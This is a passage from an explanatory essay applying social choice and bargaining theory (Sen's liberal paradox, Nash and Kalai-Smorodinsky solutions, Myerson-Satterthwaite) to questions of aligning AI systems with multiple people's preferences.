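People need to agree on shared things, such as a roof or a vacant lot, while Ana can have her blunt chatbot and Ben his gentle one without agreeing on either. But Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that letting people decide private matters for themselves can conflict with the Pareto condition.

Sen calls a person decisive over a pair of options if her preference between them prevails whatever anybody else wants. If she prefers x to y, the group must not choose y when x is available. His examples of matters suited to individual decision are the colour of your walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly. A rule satisfies Sen's minimal liberalism if at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair. Sen proved that no rule that makes a choice for every preference profile satisfies both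 minimal liberalism and the Pareto condition.

The proof needs only one preference profile. Suppose a woman is decisive over x and y, and a man over z and w. She ranks the options w, x, y, z from best to worst, and he ranks them y, z, w, x. Her right rules out y because she prefers x, and his rules out w because he prefers z. Both prefer w to x and y to z, so the Pareto condition rules out x and z, leaving the group nothing to choose. If the two pairs share an option, three options are enough.

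### Prude, Lewd and the novel

In Sen's own example, two men, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would get even more enjoyment from the thought of Prude having to read it.

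| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

A liberal will say that Prude should decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, and that Lewd should decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it. Prude prefers that nobody read it, so his right rules out Prude reading it. Lewd prefers to read it, so his right rules out nobody reading it. The only remaining option is that Lewd reads it. But both men would rather have Prude read it, so the Pareto condition rules out that option too.

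Sen concluded that liberal values conflict with the Pareto principle. This was surprising because people usually think of the principle as a way of respecting what individuals want.

The ways around Arrow's theorem don't resolve Sen's paradox. Sen's proof doesn't use independence, so switching to the Borda count doesn't help. The proof also doesn't require a transitive collective ranking. Comparing the strength of people's preferences doesn't help either, because a rule that lets Lewd read the book only when his enjoyment outweighs Prude's disgust doesn't make Lewd decisive over whether he reads it.

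### Mishra's example

Mishra applies Sen's theorem to AI with a modified version of this story. Two people, A and B, give feedback on three outputs about a political party. Output 1 calls the party fascist, output 2 denies that it is, and output 3 calls its agenda complicated and takes neither side. From best to worst, A ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2, and B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra makes B decisive between outputs 1 and 3, which places 3 above 1, and between outputs 2 and 3, which places 2 above 3. He concludes that these rights are inconsistent with the Pareto condition.

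Both rights are compatible with the only preference that A and B share, which is for output 3 over output 1, because the collective ranking 2, 3, 1 respects all three. Giving both rights to B is probably a mistake, since Mishra justifies one of them by what A would not want to reveal. But giving that right to A instead would not change the result, because A also prefers output 3 to output 1.

The mistake seems to be in B's ranking. A's ranking matches Prude's if output 1 stands for Prude reading the book, output 2 for Lewd reading it and output 3 for nobody reading it. Lewd's ranking would then be 1, 2, 3, and giving B that ranking restores the contradiction: A's right puts 3 above 1, B's right puts 2 above 3, and both people prefer 1 to 2. However, B strongly opposes calling the party fascist and so can hardly put output 1 first, which means Mishra would need to change the story as well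 as the numbers.

Sen's theorem doesn't depend on Mishra's example, but even a corrected example would not support Mishra's inference that every model trained with RLHF is misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen proved only that each rule fails at some profile of preferences, and the users of a particular model may have a different profile. Where a rule does fail, it may respect everybody's rights and violate the Pareto condition instead.

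The example also fits minimal liberalism poorly, because a shared model gives both people the same output. What it writes about a political party is no more A's private business than B's.

### One chatbot each

Sen's condition fits much better when everyone has their own AI system. Per-person alignment makes Ana and Ben each decisive over the tone of their own chatbot. Suppose each cares more about the tone of the other's chatbot than about the tone of their own. Ana thinks gentle answers are making Ben complacent, and Ben thinks blunt answers are making Ana harsh.

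| | Ben's chatbot is gentle | Ben's chatbot is blunt |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's chatbot is blunt | Third choice for both | Ana's first choice, Ben's last |
| Ana's chatbot is gentle | Ana's last choice, Ben's first | Second choice for both |

Ana prefers a blunt chatbot whatever tone Ben's has, and Ben prefers a gentle one whatever tone Ana's has. If each chatbot does what its principal wants, both people get their third choice, although both would prefer Ana to have the gentle chatbot and Ben the blunt one. Allan Gibbard gave an example with the same structure, in which neighbours who dislike each other choose the colours of their houses.

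Sen's theorem applies to per-person alignment as much as to aggregate targets. A developer who gives each person an AI that is decisive over her own sphere has adopted minimal liberalism, and must accept that for some sets of preferences, everybody will prefer another outcome. A developer who builds one system for everyone faces the same conflict, and can put either rights or the Pareto condition first. aashishreddy treats Sen's theorem as a reason to give up on social alignment and build individually tailored AIs. But tailored AIs are only one way of putting rights ahead of the Pareto condition. That may be the right priority if privacy matters more than satisfying everyone's preferences, but the developer of a shared system can protect privacy for the same reason.

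How much this matters depends on how often people have such preferences. Julian Blau showed in 1975 that the paradox arises only when people are "nosy", meaning that they care about other people's private choices. Few people care how their neighbours sleep, but more probably care what a chatbot tells their children, their partner or voters for the other party. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) is fairly reassuring about rights that all members of a community agree to in a constitution. If the constitution protects the right actions, conflicts with the Pareto condition will be unlikely, and any losses will be small.

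The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a "republican" account of freedom, which he has compared with Sen's. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that this kind of freedom runs into a version of Sen's paradox, and that republicans have a harder time escaping it by assuming that the preferences that cause it won't occur. This seems right, since republicans don't want anyone's freedom to depend on other people's goodwill.

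Another response is to limit the rights. Donald Saari and Anne Petron describe a solution in which a person is decisive only if her choice doesn't impose "strong negative externalities" on others. In Sen's example, Lewd's decision to read takes Prude from his first choice to his last, and Prude's refusal to read does the same to Lewd, so plausibly neither man would keep his right. The problem is that your claim to read something would weaken as your neighbour's objection to it grew.

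Sen preferred to limit the nosy preferences. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) describes his solution, which relies on a "liberal individual" who asks that her preferences count only when they are compatible with what others want in their own protected spheres. If Ana were liberal in this sense, she might still regret that Ben's chatbot flatters him, but her regret would not count towards a unanimous preference for changing it. Developers could build this restraint into everyone's AI system. Each system would then ignore some of what its principal wants, so developers would be giving up a little individual alignment to protect other people's privacy.

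### Waiving and trading rights

Most critics of Sen blame his definition of a right. Ordinarily, people can trade a right for something else. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and neither would lose a right against his will. A defender of premise 5 will like this reply because it makes Sen's paradox another reason to bargain.

Prude needs a promise from Lewd because Lewd could still read the book after him. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, therefore assumes that Prude will read it only if no one else does. If only one person could ever read the book, Prude wouldn't need a contract. He could take it first, knowing that Lewd would otherwise read it. Ana likewise needs a promise from Ben, because if she makes her chatbot gentle first, he can leave his as it is and enjoy his favourite outcome.

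Gibbard's 1974 proposal treats a person as having waived a right whenever using it would backfire. If Prude insists on his right not to read the book, Lewd can use his own right to read it, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. The rule therefore sets Prude's right aside. Lewd keeps his right, which rules out leaving the book unread, and the Pareto condition rules out Lewd reading it, so Prude reads it. Gibbard showed that a rule can satisfy the Pareto condition and respect every unwaived right at every profile.

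This solves the logical problem, but Gibbard's rule derives the waiver from everyone's preferences, so Prude may never have agreed to it. An AI system that worked this way could waive its principal's rights because it predicted that she would do badly by using them. The system has to ask her if the waiver is to have the authority of consent.

In *The Libertarian resolution of the Paretian liberal paradox* (1987), Alon Harel and Shmuel Nitzan let people trade rights with each other. Prude's right covers a choice between his first and second options, while Lewd's covers a choice between Prude's first and last. Prude might therefore prefer Lewd's right to his own. Lewd has the same reason to want Prude's right, since it covers a choice between Lewd's first and last options. If they swap, Lewd chooses Prude reading the book over nobody reading it, and Prude chooses nobody reading it over Lewd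 reading it. The resulting ranking is "Prude reads it, nobody reads it, Lewd reads it", which has no cycle and fits their shared preference for Prude reading it over Lewd reading it.

After the swap, each man controls what the other reads. Gotoh and colleagues deny that Harel and Nitzan's scheme deserves to be called "libertarian". An alternative is to try to assign rights that nobody would want to exchange. Gekker (1991), in *On the impossibility of an envy-free Paretian liberal*, compared this idea with the search for fair distributions, defined several kinds of fair rights assignment, and obtained both possibility and impossibility results.

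Sen replied to the contract view that such agreements are unstable and that enforcing them is intrusive. Once the two men have signed, Prude does best by leaving the book closed, and Lewd by reading it in secret. To enforce the agreement, someone would have to check that Prude was really reading and not just turning the pages, which would invade the private life the rights were meant to protect.

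Sen also doubted that people who respect each other's privacy would want a contract of this kind, even if they could enforce it. In *Rights*, Sen (1996) thought that reflecting on the paradox could change how we interpret unanimity. Ana and Ben both prefer the gentle chatbot for her and the blunt one for him. But each would accept a worse chatbot to change the other's, and an arrangement they support for this reason may not be a mutual benefit.

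### Rights as game forms

Nozick had a different objection to Sen. He thought that rights restrict which outcomes are open to collective choice, rather than ranking them, and that any ranking applies only to the outcomes that remain. Later writers developed this idea with game forms, the lists of strategies and outcomes used in Gibbard's 1973 theorem. On this view, Ana's right over her chatbot means that she may choose either setting and nobody may stop her. *Individual Rights and Legal Validity* (1996) notes that rights defined this way don't refer to preferences.

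Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura argued in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992) that Sen's definition often conflicts with our intuitive idea of a right, and they gave a counterexample. In a similar case, Ana and Ben each choose a white or blue shirt without knowing what the other will wear. Ana wants to match Ben, preferably in white, and Ben wants to avoid matching her. Ana's worst outcome is wearing white while Ben wears blue, so she plays it safe and wears blue. Ben wears white, and Ana wishes she had too. Sen's condition rules out this outcome because Ana prefers another that differs only in her own shirt, even though nobody interfered with her choice.

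This is a convincing objection to Sen's definition. It also fits AI systems well, since a loyal system can carry out its principal's choices even if it cannot guarantee that she will like the result.

Rights and the Pareto condition still conflict under the new definition when people face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a dominant strategy but both would do better if both chose their other strategy. Ana and Ben face one. Prude and Lewd do too if each has his own copy, assuming that Lewd would most like both of them to read and Prude would like this least. Lewd then reads regardless of what Prude does, and Prude refuses regardless of what Lewd does, but both would prefer that only Prude read.

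According to Gotoh and colleagues, the economists and philosophers who proposed game forms wanted a better account of rights and did not claim to have eliminated Sen's conflict. *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes* (Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini, 1997) gives conditions under which a game form produces the conflict, for several assumptions about how players choose their strategies.

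Sen's answer, which Gotoh and colleagues quote, was that "we must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'". Someone still has to decide which strategies each person may use, such as whether Ana's system may ask Ben's what it has been telling him, or offer Ben money to change the settings. In an example that Gotoh and colleagues use, a smoker and a non-smoker share a public space, and we can't tell from a list of what each can do whether the right to smoke takes priority over the right to clean air.

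Gotoh and colleagues treat this earlier decision as a collective choice. People rank combinations of an outcome and the procedure that produces it, and a rule turns these rankings into a decision about who gets which rights. They find the conditions under which some such rule meets requirements much like Arrow's and always leaves purely private matters to the individual. This helps the case for per-person alignment, because a consistent collective decision can sometimes create the private spheres that the design relies on. But an aggregation rule makes that decision, and premise 5 was that bargaining would need no such rule.

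### Contracts that software enforces

AI agents could weaken Sen's reply if they can make binding agreements, though that is itself difficult. Ana's and Ben's systems might agree to switch at the same moment, hers to gentle and his to blunt, and not to switch back unless both Ana and Ben approve. Neither person could then break the agreement by changing a setting.

People would not solve this problem just by being able to predict each other. *On the meta-strategic inconsistency of a Paretian liberal* (Gekker, 1990) shows that one proposed solution, in which people decide how to use their rights by anticipating each other, fails if each can predict the other completely. Ana's case suggests why, since she still does better with a blunt chatbot if her system is certain that Ben's will be blunt.

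Enforcement could also be less intrusive than Sen feared, because the two systems could confirm their settings to each other without revealing any conversations. But Ana could still get her blunt answers from another company's chatbot. To prevent that, the agreement would have to cover everything she reads, and her own AI system would have to monitor her on Ben's behalf. Prude's promise to read the book would be even harder to enforce. No setting can make him pay attention, and tracking his eyes or testing him on each chapter would be the kind of supervision Sen had in mind. So binding agreements weaken Sen's reply considerably when a machine carries out the whole promise, but much less when a person has to.

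They also change the relation between an AI system and its principal. Suppose Ana decides after a month that she wants blunt answers again, and Ben refuses to release her. If her system obeys her, the agreement is as unstable as Sen expected. If it refuses, she is no longer decisive over her own chatbot. A defender of bargaining can accept this, because Ana chose to bind herself, as people do whenever they sign a contract. But the law doesn't enforce everything people consent to. Common-law courts will often make a singer who breaks a contract pay damages, but they generally won't order her to sing.

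Easier bargaining may also produce more deals of this kind. Few people now try to buy control over what a neighbour reads, partly because such a deal would be embarrassing to propose and almost impossible to enforce. Personal advocates would remove much of this accidental protection. Ben's agent could make Ana's agent an offer whenever he disapproved of something in her private life. She could tell her agent to reject all such offers, and many people probably would. She and Ben would then each keep their current chatbot, an outcome both rank third.

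## Rival standards for a fair bargain

Two people who want to make a deal usually have several to choose from. Suppose Ana and Ben have rented a computer together for 20 hours, and neither can use it until they agree how to divide the time. Ana gets a utility of 1 from each hour. Ben gets ½ from each of his first 16 hours and nothing from any more. If u₁ is Ana's utility and u₂ is Ben's, they can reach any outcome where u₁ + 2u₂ is at most 20 and u₂ is at most 8. If they don't agree, they end up at the fallback point, (0, 0).

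Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed choosing the agreement with the largest product of the two people's gains over the fallback. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, defended giving each person the same fraction of the most she could gain from any acceptable agreement. The egalitarian solution, from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), gives everyone the largest possible equal gain. A utilitarian would choose the agreement with the largest total gain. In the table, d is the fallback and a is the most each person could get.

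| Solution | Formula | Ana's utility (and hours) | Ben's utility | Ben's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | maximise (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | largest gains with (u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂) | 11.1 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Egalitarian | largest gains with u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂ | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Utilitarian | maximise u₁ + u₂ | 20 | 0 | 0 |

### Nash's conditions

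Like Arrow, Nash wrote down conditions and asked what satisfies them. In the modern wording there are four.

- Pareto optimality: no other feasible agreement would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same when the two people swap places, they get equal utilities.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one person's utility scale does not change the agreement.
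- Contraction independence: if some agreements become unavailable, but the chosen one is still available and the fallback is the same, the choice stays the same.

Nash proved that only his solution satisfies all four, and the computer example shows how the proof works. Scale invariance allows Ben's utilities to be doubled. Without his 16-hour limit, the two utilities can then add up to at most 20, so the problem is symmetric between Ana and Ben. Symmetry and Pareto optimality therefore require (10, 10), which is (10, 5) in the original units. Restoring the limit removes only agreements that give Ben more than 16 hours, so (10, 5) is still available, and contraction independence requires choosing it.

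Many writers call this last condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it is not Arrow's condition of that name. It is about removing alternatives, as in Arrow's story of the dead candidate, not about changes in people's preferences. Nash defended the condition by imagining two people who think one bargain is fair when many are possible. They should be willing to promise not to pursue some of the other bargains, and the promise shouldn't change which one they think is fair.

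### An improvement that hurts Ben

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with a condition for when new agreements become possible. In the slightly weaker form that Kıbrıs (2008) gives in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, nobody should lose from the new agreements if the most each person could get stays the same. This form leads to the same solution for two people.

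Nash's solution fails this test. Suppose a software update lets Ben's work run in the background once Ana has used the computer for four hours, which gives him a utility of ¼ for each further hour she uses. The update does Ana no harm, and it makes Ben better off under any division that gives Ana more than four hours. But Nash's solution now gives Ana 18 hours, with utilities of (18, 4.5), so Ben's utility falls from 5 to 4.5. This happens because each hour Ana uses beyond four now reduces Ben's utility by less, so the product of their utilities is largest when she gets many more hours. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, both people gain, with utilities rising from (11.1, 4.4) to (13.8, 5.5).

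Only Nash's solution satisfies his four conditions, and it fails this fifth one, so no bargaining solution satisfies all five. Bargaining theory therefore has an impossibility result much like Arrow's.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has a similar weakness when the most that one person could get changes. If Ben finds a use for the last four hours, his highest possible utility rises from 8 to 10, and the solution moves from (11.1, 4.4) to (10, 5). Ana loses even though every earlier agreement is still possible. Of the solutions in the table, only the egalitarian one guarantees that new possibilities never hurt anyone.

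| Condition | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no | no |
| Contraction independence | yes | no | yes | yes |
| New agreements hurt nobody if each person's maximum stays the same | no | yes | yes | no |
| New agreements never hurt anybody | no | no | yes | no |

But the egalitarian solution depends on the units. Doubling the numbers that describe Ben's utility raises Ana's share from 6.7 hours to 10, although nobody's preferences have changed, so the solution needs an interpersonal comparison. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Rachmilevitch (2012) sees a basic divide between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, which treat utilities as numbers with no meaning of their own, and the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, which treat them as something concrete, such as willingness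 to pay. Someone who objects to aggregate targets because they require interpersonal comparisons should therefore avoid the egalitarian solution too.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can also conflict with Pareto optimality when more than two people bargain. Suppose Ana and Ben divide one hour, and their friend Cleo benefits fully whichever of them uses it. An equal division gives Ana and Ben half of the most each could gain, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution limits Cleo to half as well, although she could have the full benefit without anyone else losing. Roth's *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* proves that, for more than two people, no solution can be Pareto optimal across the full range of problems and also have the other properties that single out the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for two.

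### Why rankings are not enough

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that, in the two-person case, a defender of bargaining can't avoid arguments about units by using only each person's ranking of the possible agreements.

A simple case, adapted from Kıbrıs, shows why. Suppose Ben has no 16-hour limit, and let s be Ana's share of the time. We can describe Ana's preferences by s and Ben's by 1 − s, or Ana's by √s and Ben's by 1 − √s, since each person ranks the divisions the same way under both descriptions. The two numbers add up to 1 either way, so the bargaining problem looks identical, and a solution based on rankings must pick the same pair of numbers both times. It must also pick the same division both times, because nobody's ranking has changed. But the pair (½, ½) gives Ana half the time under the first description and a quarter under the second. Only three outcomes meet both requirements: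 Ana gets everything, Ben gets everything, or they fail to agree. *An ordinal solution to bargaining problems with many players* (Safra and Samet, 2004) notes one further candidate, which gives each person the most she could get, but Ana and Ben can't both have the whole 20 hours.

In the preprint *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) thought the result reflected real bargaining, in which people have to decide how badly they want something. However, the result assumes a continuous range of agreements. Kıbrıs points out that many solutions based on rankings exist when the number of possible agreements is finite. The result also applies only to two people. Shapley found a symmetric and Pareto-optimal solution for three people that uses only rankings, and Safra and Samet extended it to larger groups. So rankings can be enough in some negotiations, but not when two people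 are dividing something continuous, such as time or money.

Information about how strongly each person feels is therefore useful in bargaining. But Sen showed in 1970 that it doesn't remove Arrow's impossibility unless we can also compare utilities between people. This is because independence allows a rule to use information about only two alternatives at a time. Suppose Ana's utilities for two deals are 10 and 4. Her zero and unit are arbitrary, so we could just as well write 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 999. We can tell from the two numbers which deal she prefers, but not how strongly. For that we would need to compare the gap with one involving a third deal, which independence rules out.

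The fallback makes such a comparison possible. If Ana gets 0 without a deal, the first deal gains her 2.5 times as much as the second, whatever zero and unit we choose for her scale. Suppose Ben also gets 0 without a deal, and his utilities for the same two deals are 5 and 8. The second deal then gains him 1.6 times as much as the first. Because Ana's ratio is larger, the first deal has the larger product, 50 against 32, and Nash's solution ranks it higher. This doesn't require comparing Ana's units with Ben's, but it makes the ranking of the two deals depend on how people value a third outcome, having no deal, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

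*The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Nakamura and Kaneko, 1979) uses the same idea to rank whole states of society. It assumes a special alternative, the origin, which is one of the worst states for everybody, and measures gains from there. So Nash's solution escapes Arrow's theorem by giving up independence, as the Borda count does. Its result also depends on the fallback, so moving the fallback can change who gets what.

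Shapley offers another way to understand Nash's choice. He thought an outcome acceptable only if we can scale people's utilities so that it is both equitable and efficient, meaning it maximises the total. If we double Ben's numbers, Nash's division becomes (10, 10). The gains are then equal, and no other agreement has a larger total. This property is attractive, but Ben could reasonably ask why that scale measures his interests correctly.

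The utilities can also reflect attitudes to risk, which seem irrelevant to fairness, because economists usually derive cardinal utilities from people's choices between gambles. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union negotiating with a candidate country over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on EU goods. Both sides prefer accession at any tariff to no accession. If the EU's utility is 1 − t and the country's is t, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all set the tariff at ½. Greater aversion to risk is enough on its own to give the country a worse deal. If its utility is √t instead, the Nash tariff falls to ⅓ and the other two fall to about 0.38.

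### Agreeing on a standard

Ana does best if she and Ben maximise the total, next best under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, third under Nash's, and worst under the egalitarian one. Ben's order is the reverse. If their AI systems bargain over which standard to use, they face the same conflict as when they bargained over the hours. They would also have to agree on any standard for choosing among these standards.

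Bargaining in money can end this regress. Nash observed that if each person's utility rises roughly in proportion to the money she has, we can measure both utilities in money, and the bargainers should make equal profits. If a unit of utility is worth €1 to both people in the example, Ana uses the computer for all 20 hours and pays Ben €10. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all recommend this, and it gives the largest total. This helps Krier's proposal, because the advocates in it mostly bargain in money. But the approximation fails when the sums are large compared with what people own, and anyone who thinks a euro matters more to the poorer person will still want a different split.

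Another reply is that AI systems don't need to agree on a standard, because self-interested negotiation will lead to one. Kıbrıs describes a game in which two players take turns proposing a division, which the other player accepts or refuses. Economists have shown that as the players become more patient, the result approaches Nash's solution, although neither is trying to be fair.

Eric van Damme's 1986 game deals with the regress more directly. Each player announces a bargaining solution. If the two conflict, the game removes every agreement that gives a player more than her own solution gives her, applies both solutions to the remaining agreements, and repeats. Suppose Ana's system announces the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives (11.1, 4.4), and Ben's announces Nash's, which gives (10, 5). The game removes all agreements that give Ana more than 11.1 or Ben more than 5. Nash's solution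 stays at (10, 5) because it satisfies contraction independence. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to (10.5, 4.7), then to (10.3, 4.9), and keeps approaching (10, 5). Van Damme showed that, for a large class of solutions, the only equilibrium is for both players to announce Nash's.

The result in this reply depends on how the game resolves conflicts. The game does so by removing agreements, and Nash's solution is designed to stay the same when unchosen agreements are removed. Hervé Moulin designed a different game in 1984 whose equilibria give the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and Miyagawa later designed a family of games that produces many other solutions. This supports the relocation claim, because whoever writes the protocol for AI negotiations can choose the standard by choosing the game.

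The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf has suggested that bargaining solutions are conventions, which people can reach by learning from experience and by settling on outcomes that stand out. This seems to describe realistically how many human groups avoid the regress. Whether it works for AI systems depends on whether they share a convention when they first meet, and they may not if different companies train them separately.

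### Agents trained to different standards

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested what happens when bargaining agents follow different standards of fairness. In their simplest game, two agents repeatedly choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. Choosing B together gives the largest total, while choosing S together is best for the worse-off agent. Tossing a shared coin to choose between B and S gives the largest Nash product. All three standards are reasonable, but an agent that follows one can end up with nothing against an agent that follows another.

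Stastny and colleagues trained agents in pairs and then matched agents from different pairs. In games with only one obvious way to cooperate, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the strangers typically cooperated. In the bargaining games, agents did slightly worse with strangers trained to the same standard, and much worse with strangers trained to a different one.

In a more complicated game, a red and a blue agent moved around a grid and collected coins. They had to collect some coins together, which gave the largest total but benefited one agent more than the other. A standard that also counted inequality allowed the disadvantaged agent to sometimes take a coin for itself. Agents trained only to maximise the total classified some of these moves as cheating and punished them. On a scale where 0 means that cooperation failed and 1 is the best result under either standard, one pairing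 of agents with different standards scored 0.12. Two agents trained on the total scored 0.82, and two trained on the standard that counted inequality scored 0.95. But when the agents in the failed pairing swapped standards, they scored 0.92. Different standards probably cause trouble only when one agent claims something that the other doesn't think it should have.

Stastny and colleagues then built more flexible agents, each with a set of acceptable standards. When such an agent detected that its partner was following a different standard, it picked again at random from its own set instead of punishing the partner. In the coin game, making the second agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69. In the simpler game, the two agents failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable standard in common.

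However, when a flexible agent met an inflexible one, the flexible agent adopted the other's standard. Each principal therefore has a reason to want an inflexible agent, but two inflexible agents with different standards will fail to agree. Stastny and colleagues show mathematically that some trade-off between cooperating with strangers and resisting exploitation remains even if the agents can communicate.

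The agents in these experiments were small neural networks that researchers trained from scratch for a single game. They knew each other's payoffs but had no way to discuss what was fair. Stastny and colleagues hoped that later agents could settle disagreements by deliberating about the conditions behind each bargaining solution. Agents based on language models can at least hold such a discussion. They may also start with similar ideas of fairness, because developers train them on much of the same text. But if they disagree, the agent that refuses to compromise still has an advantage.

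### One AI that computes the bargain

A single AI system could avoid this problem by working out the bargain for everybody. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy has suggested that one powerful system could learn all its users' utility functions and apply a bargaining solution to them. She takes everyone's death as the fallback, assuming that people would otherwise build an AI system that kills them. The bargain could then never leave a user with an outcome that user considers worse than death.

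The choice of standard still matters. Kosoy thinks that if millions of people want something unpleasant to happen to a notorious person, Nash's solution might leave him better off than dead but still badly off. She expects the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to protect him better, because it raises the smallest fraction of what they could hope for that any user gets.

Kosoy also proposes that the system bargain in two rounds. The first round treats each user as if everyone else's experiences were already as she would like, so her wishes about other people's lives have no influence. The result becomes the fallback for the second round, which uses people's full preferences. This resembles Sen's proposal to disregard nosy preferences, except that users can still make trades based on those preferences in the second round.

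Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, also want AI systems to act on the agreements that the people affected would make under ideal conditions. They define the ideal agreement, in one version, as the arrangement with the largest Nash product. Finding it can take a lot of computing and information, so the system may simulate a negotiation or follow a rule, depending on which method gives the largest expected product after a deduction for the computing and information it uses.

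Nash's solution doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's utility, but subtracting the cost of computing from the product brings that dependence back. If we double the numbers that describe Ben's utility, every product doubles while the cost stays the same. The system might then switch from a simple rule to a simulated negotiation, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Both proposals use a bargaining solution as an aggregate target. A critic who accepts premise 2, that aggregate targets are arbitrary, must also object to these. But the same objection applies to separate AI systems that follow a bargaining solution, because each solution violates some reasonable condition whoever calculates it. If Nash's four conditions justify (10, 5) when Ana's and Ben's systems negotiate, they are also a good reason for a single system to aim for it. With separate systems, though,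 Ana can tell hers to refuse the deal, and then neither she nor Ben can use the computer.

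## Private information, hold-outs and unstable coalitions

Ana and Ben know what each hour of computer time is worth to the other. Real negotiators usually don't, and they have reasons to hide what a deal is worth to them. If a seller who would take €50 asks for more and a buyer who would pay €60 offers less, they can miss a deal that would have benefited both.

Many people think the Coase theorem rules out these problems once transaction costs are low enough. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) gives a version he considers valid, in which rational agents with no transaction costs will allocate resources efficiently, whoever holds the rights at the start. He counts dozens of other versions, many of them inconsistent with one another. Coase didn't intend to state a theorem. In his 1960 article, he used costless negotiation as a convenient fiction to criticise the standard theory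 of pollution taxes, and he spent about two thirds of the article on externalities and the costs of coordination in the real world. The economist George Stigler named the theorem in a 1966 textbook.

Some critics call the theorem a tautology. It is one if "transaction costs" include anything that can stop people from reaching a good deal, including secrets and bluffing. But the theorem is false if the term covers only the costs of finding people, exchanging offers and writing contracts, which AI agents could plausibly cut to almost nothing.

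### One buyer and one seller

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for the simplest negotiation, in which one person owns an indivisible object and another might buy it. They made four assumptions.

- Each person knows what the object is worth to her, but knows only the range and the probabilities of the other's value. The two values are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap.
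- Both people are risk neutral, which means that they care only about their average gain in money.
- Either can refuse to take part if she expects to lose by it.
- Nobody outside the deal contributes money.

Under these assumptions, no bargaining procedure leads the two to trade exactly when the buyer values the object more. The proof covers every possible procedure because it uses the revelation principle. For any procedure, a mediator could ask both people for their true values and then play the strategies that they or their AI systems would have used. Neither would gain by lying to the mediator, because if lying helped her, her original strategy wouldn't have been her best one. So it is enough to study procedures in which people answer honestly, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that none of these is fully efficient.

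This result holds even if the negotiators are faster or cleverer. Obadia imagines many agents, each holding its principal's private information, which is the situation the theorem covers.

The loss can be modest, however. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the two people traded whenever the buyer's value was higher, their average gain would be 1/6, the maximum possible, counting the times when they don't trade as zero. The best procedure that is voluntary and needs no subsidy trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ¼. Its average gain is 9/64, or about 84% of that maximum.

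A simple game achieves this. Both people name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at 0.5 asks for 0.58, while a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers only 0.48, so they don't trade. The game loses 44% of worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the least to gain. The theorem is therefore a weak objection to bargaining over small deals between two people, such as a fee for driving down a street.

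The impossibility also depends on the possible values being continuous. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. But the impossibility returns if each value in between has even a small chance of occurring.

Whoever runs the procedure may also not want to use the best one. If the two people can trade only through a broker who maximises its own profit, the broker will arrange a trade only when their values differ by at least ½. The average gain then falls to 1/12, half of what is possible, and the broker keeps part of it. A company that hosts negotiations between AI agents could be in the broker's position.

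### Paying for honest answers

A mediator can make honesty the best policy by choosing the payments carefully. Suppose the buyer pays whatever value the seller stated, and the seller receives whatever value the buyer stated. Neither person's statement then affects her own price, only whether there is a trade, so each has a dominant strategy of telling the truth. (Gibbard's 1973 theorem doesn't exclude this, because the scheme assumes that people value money in a simple way.)

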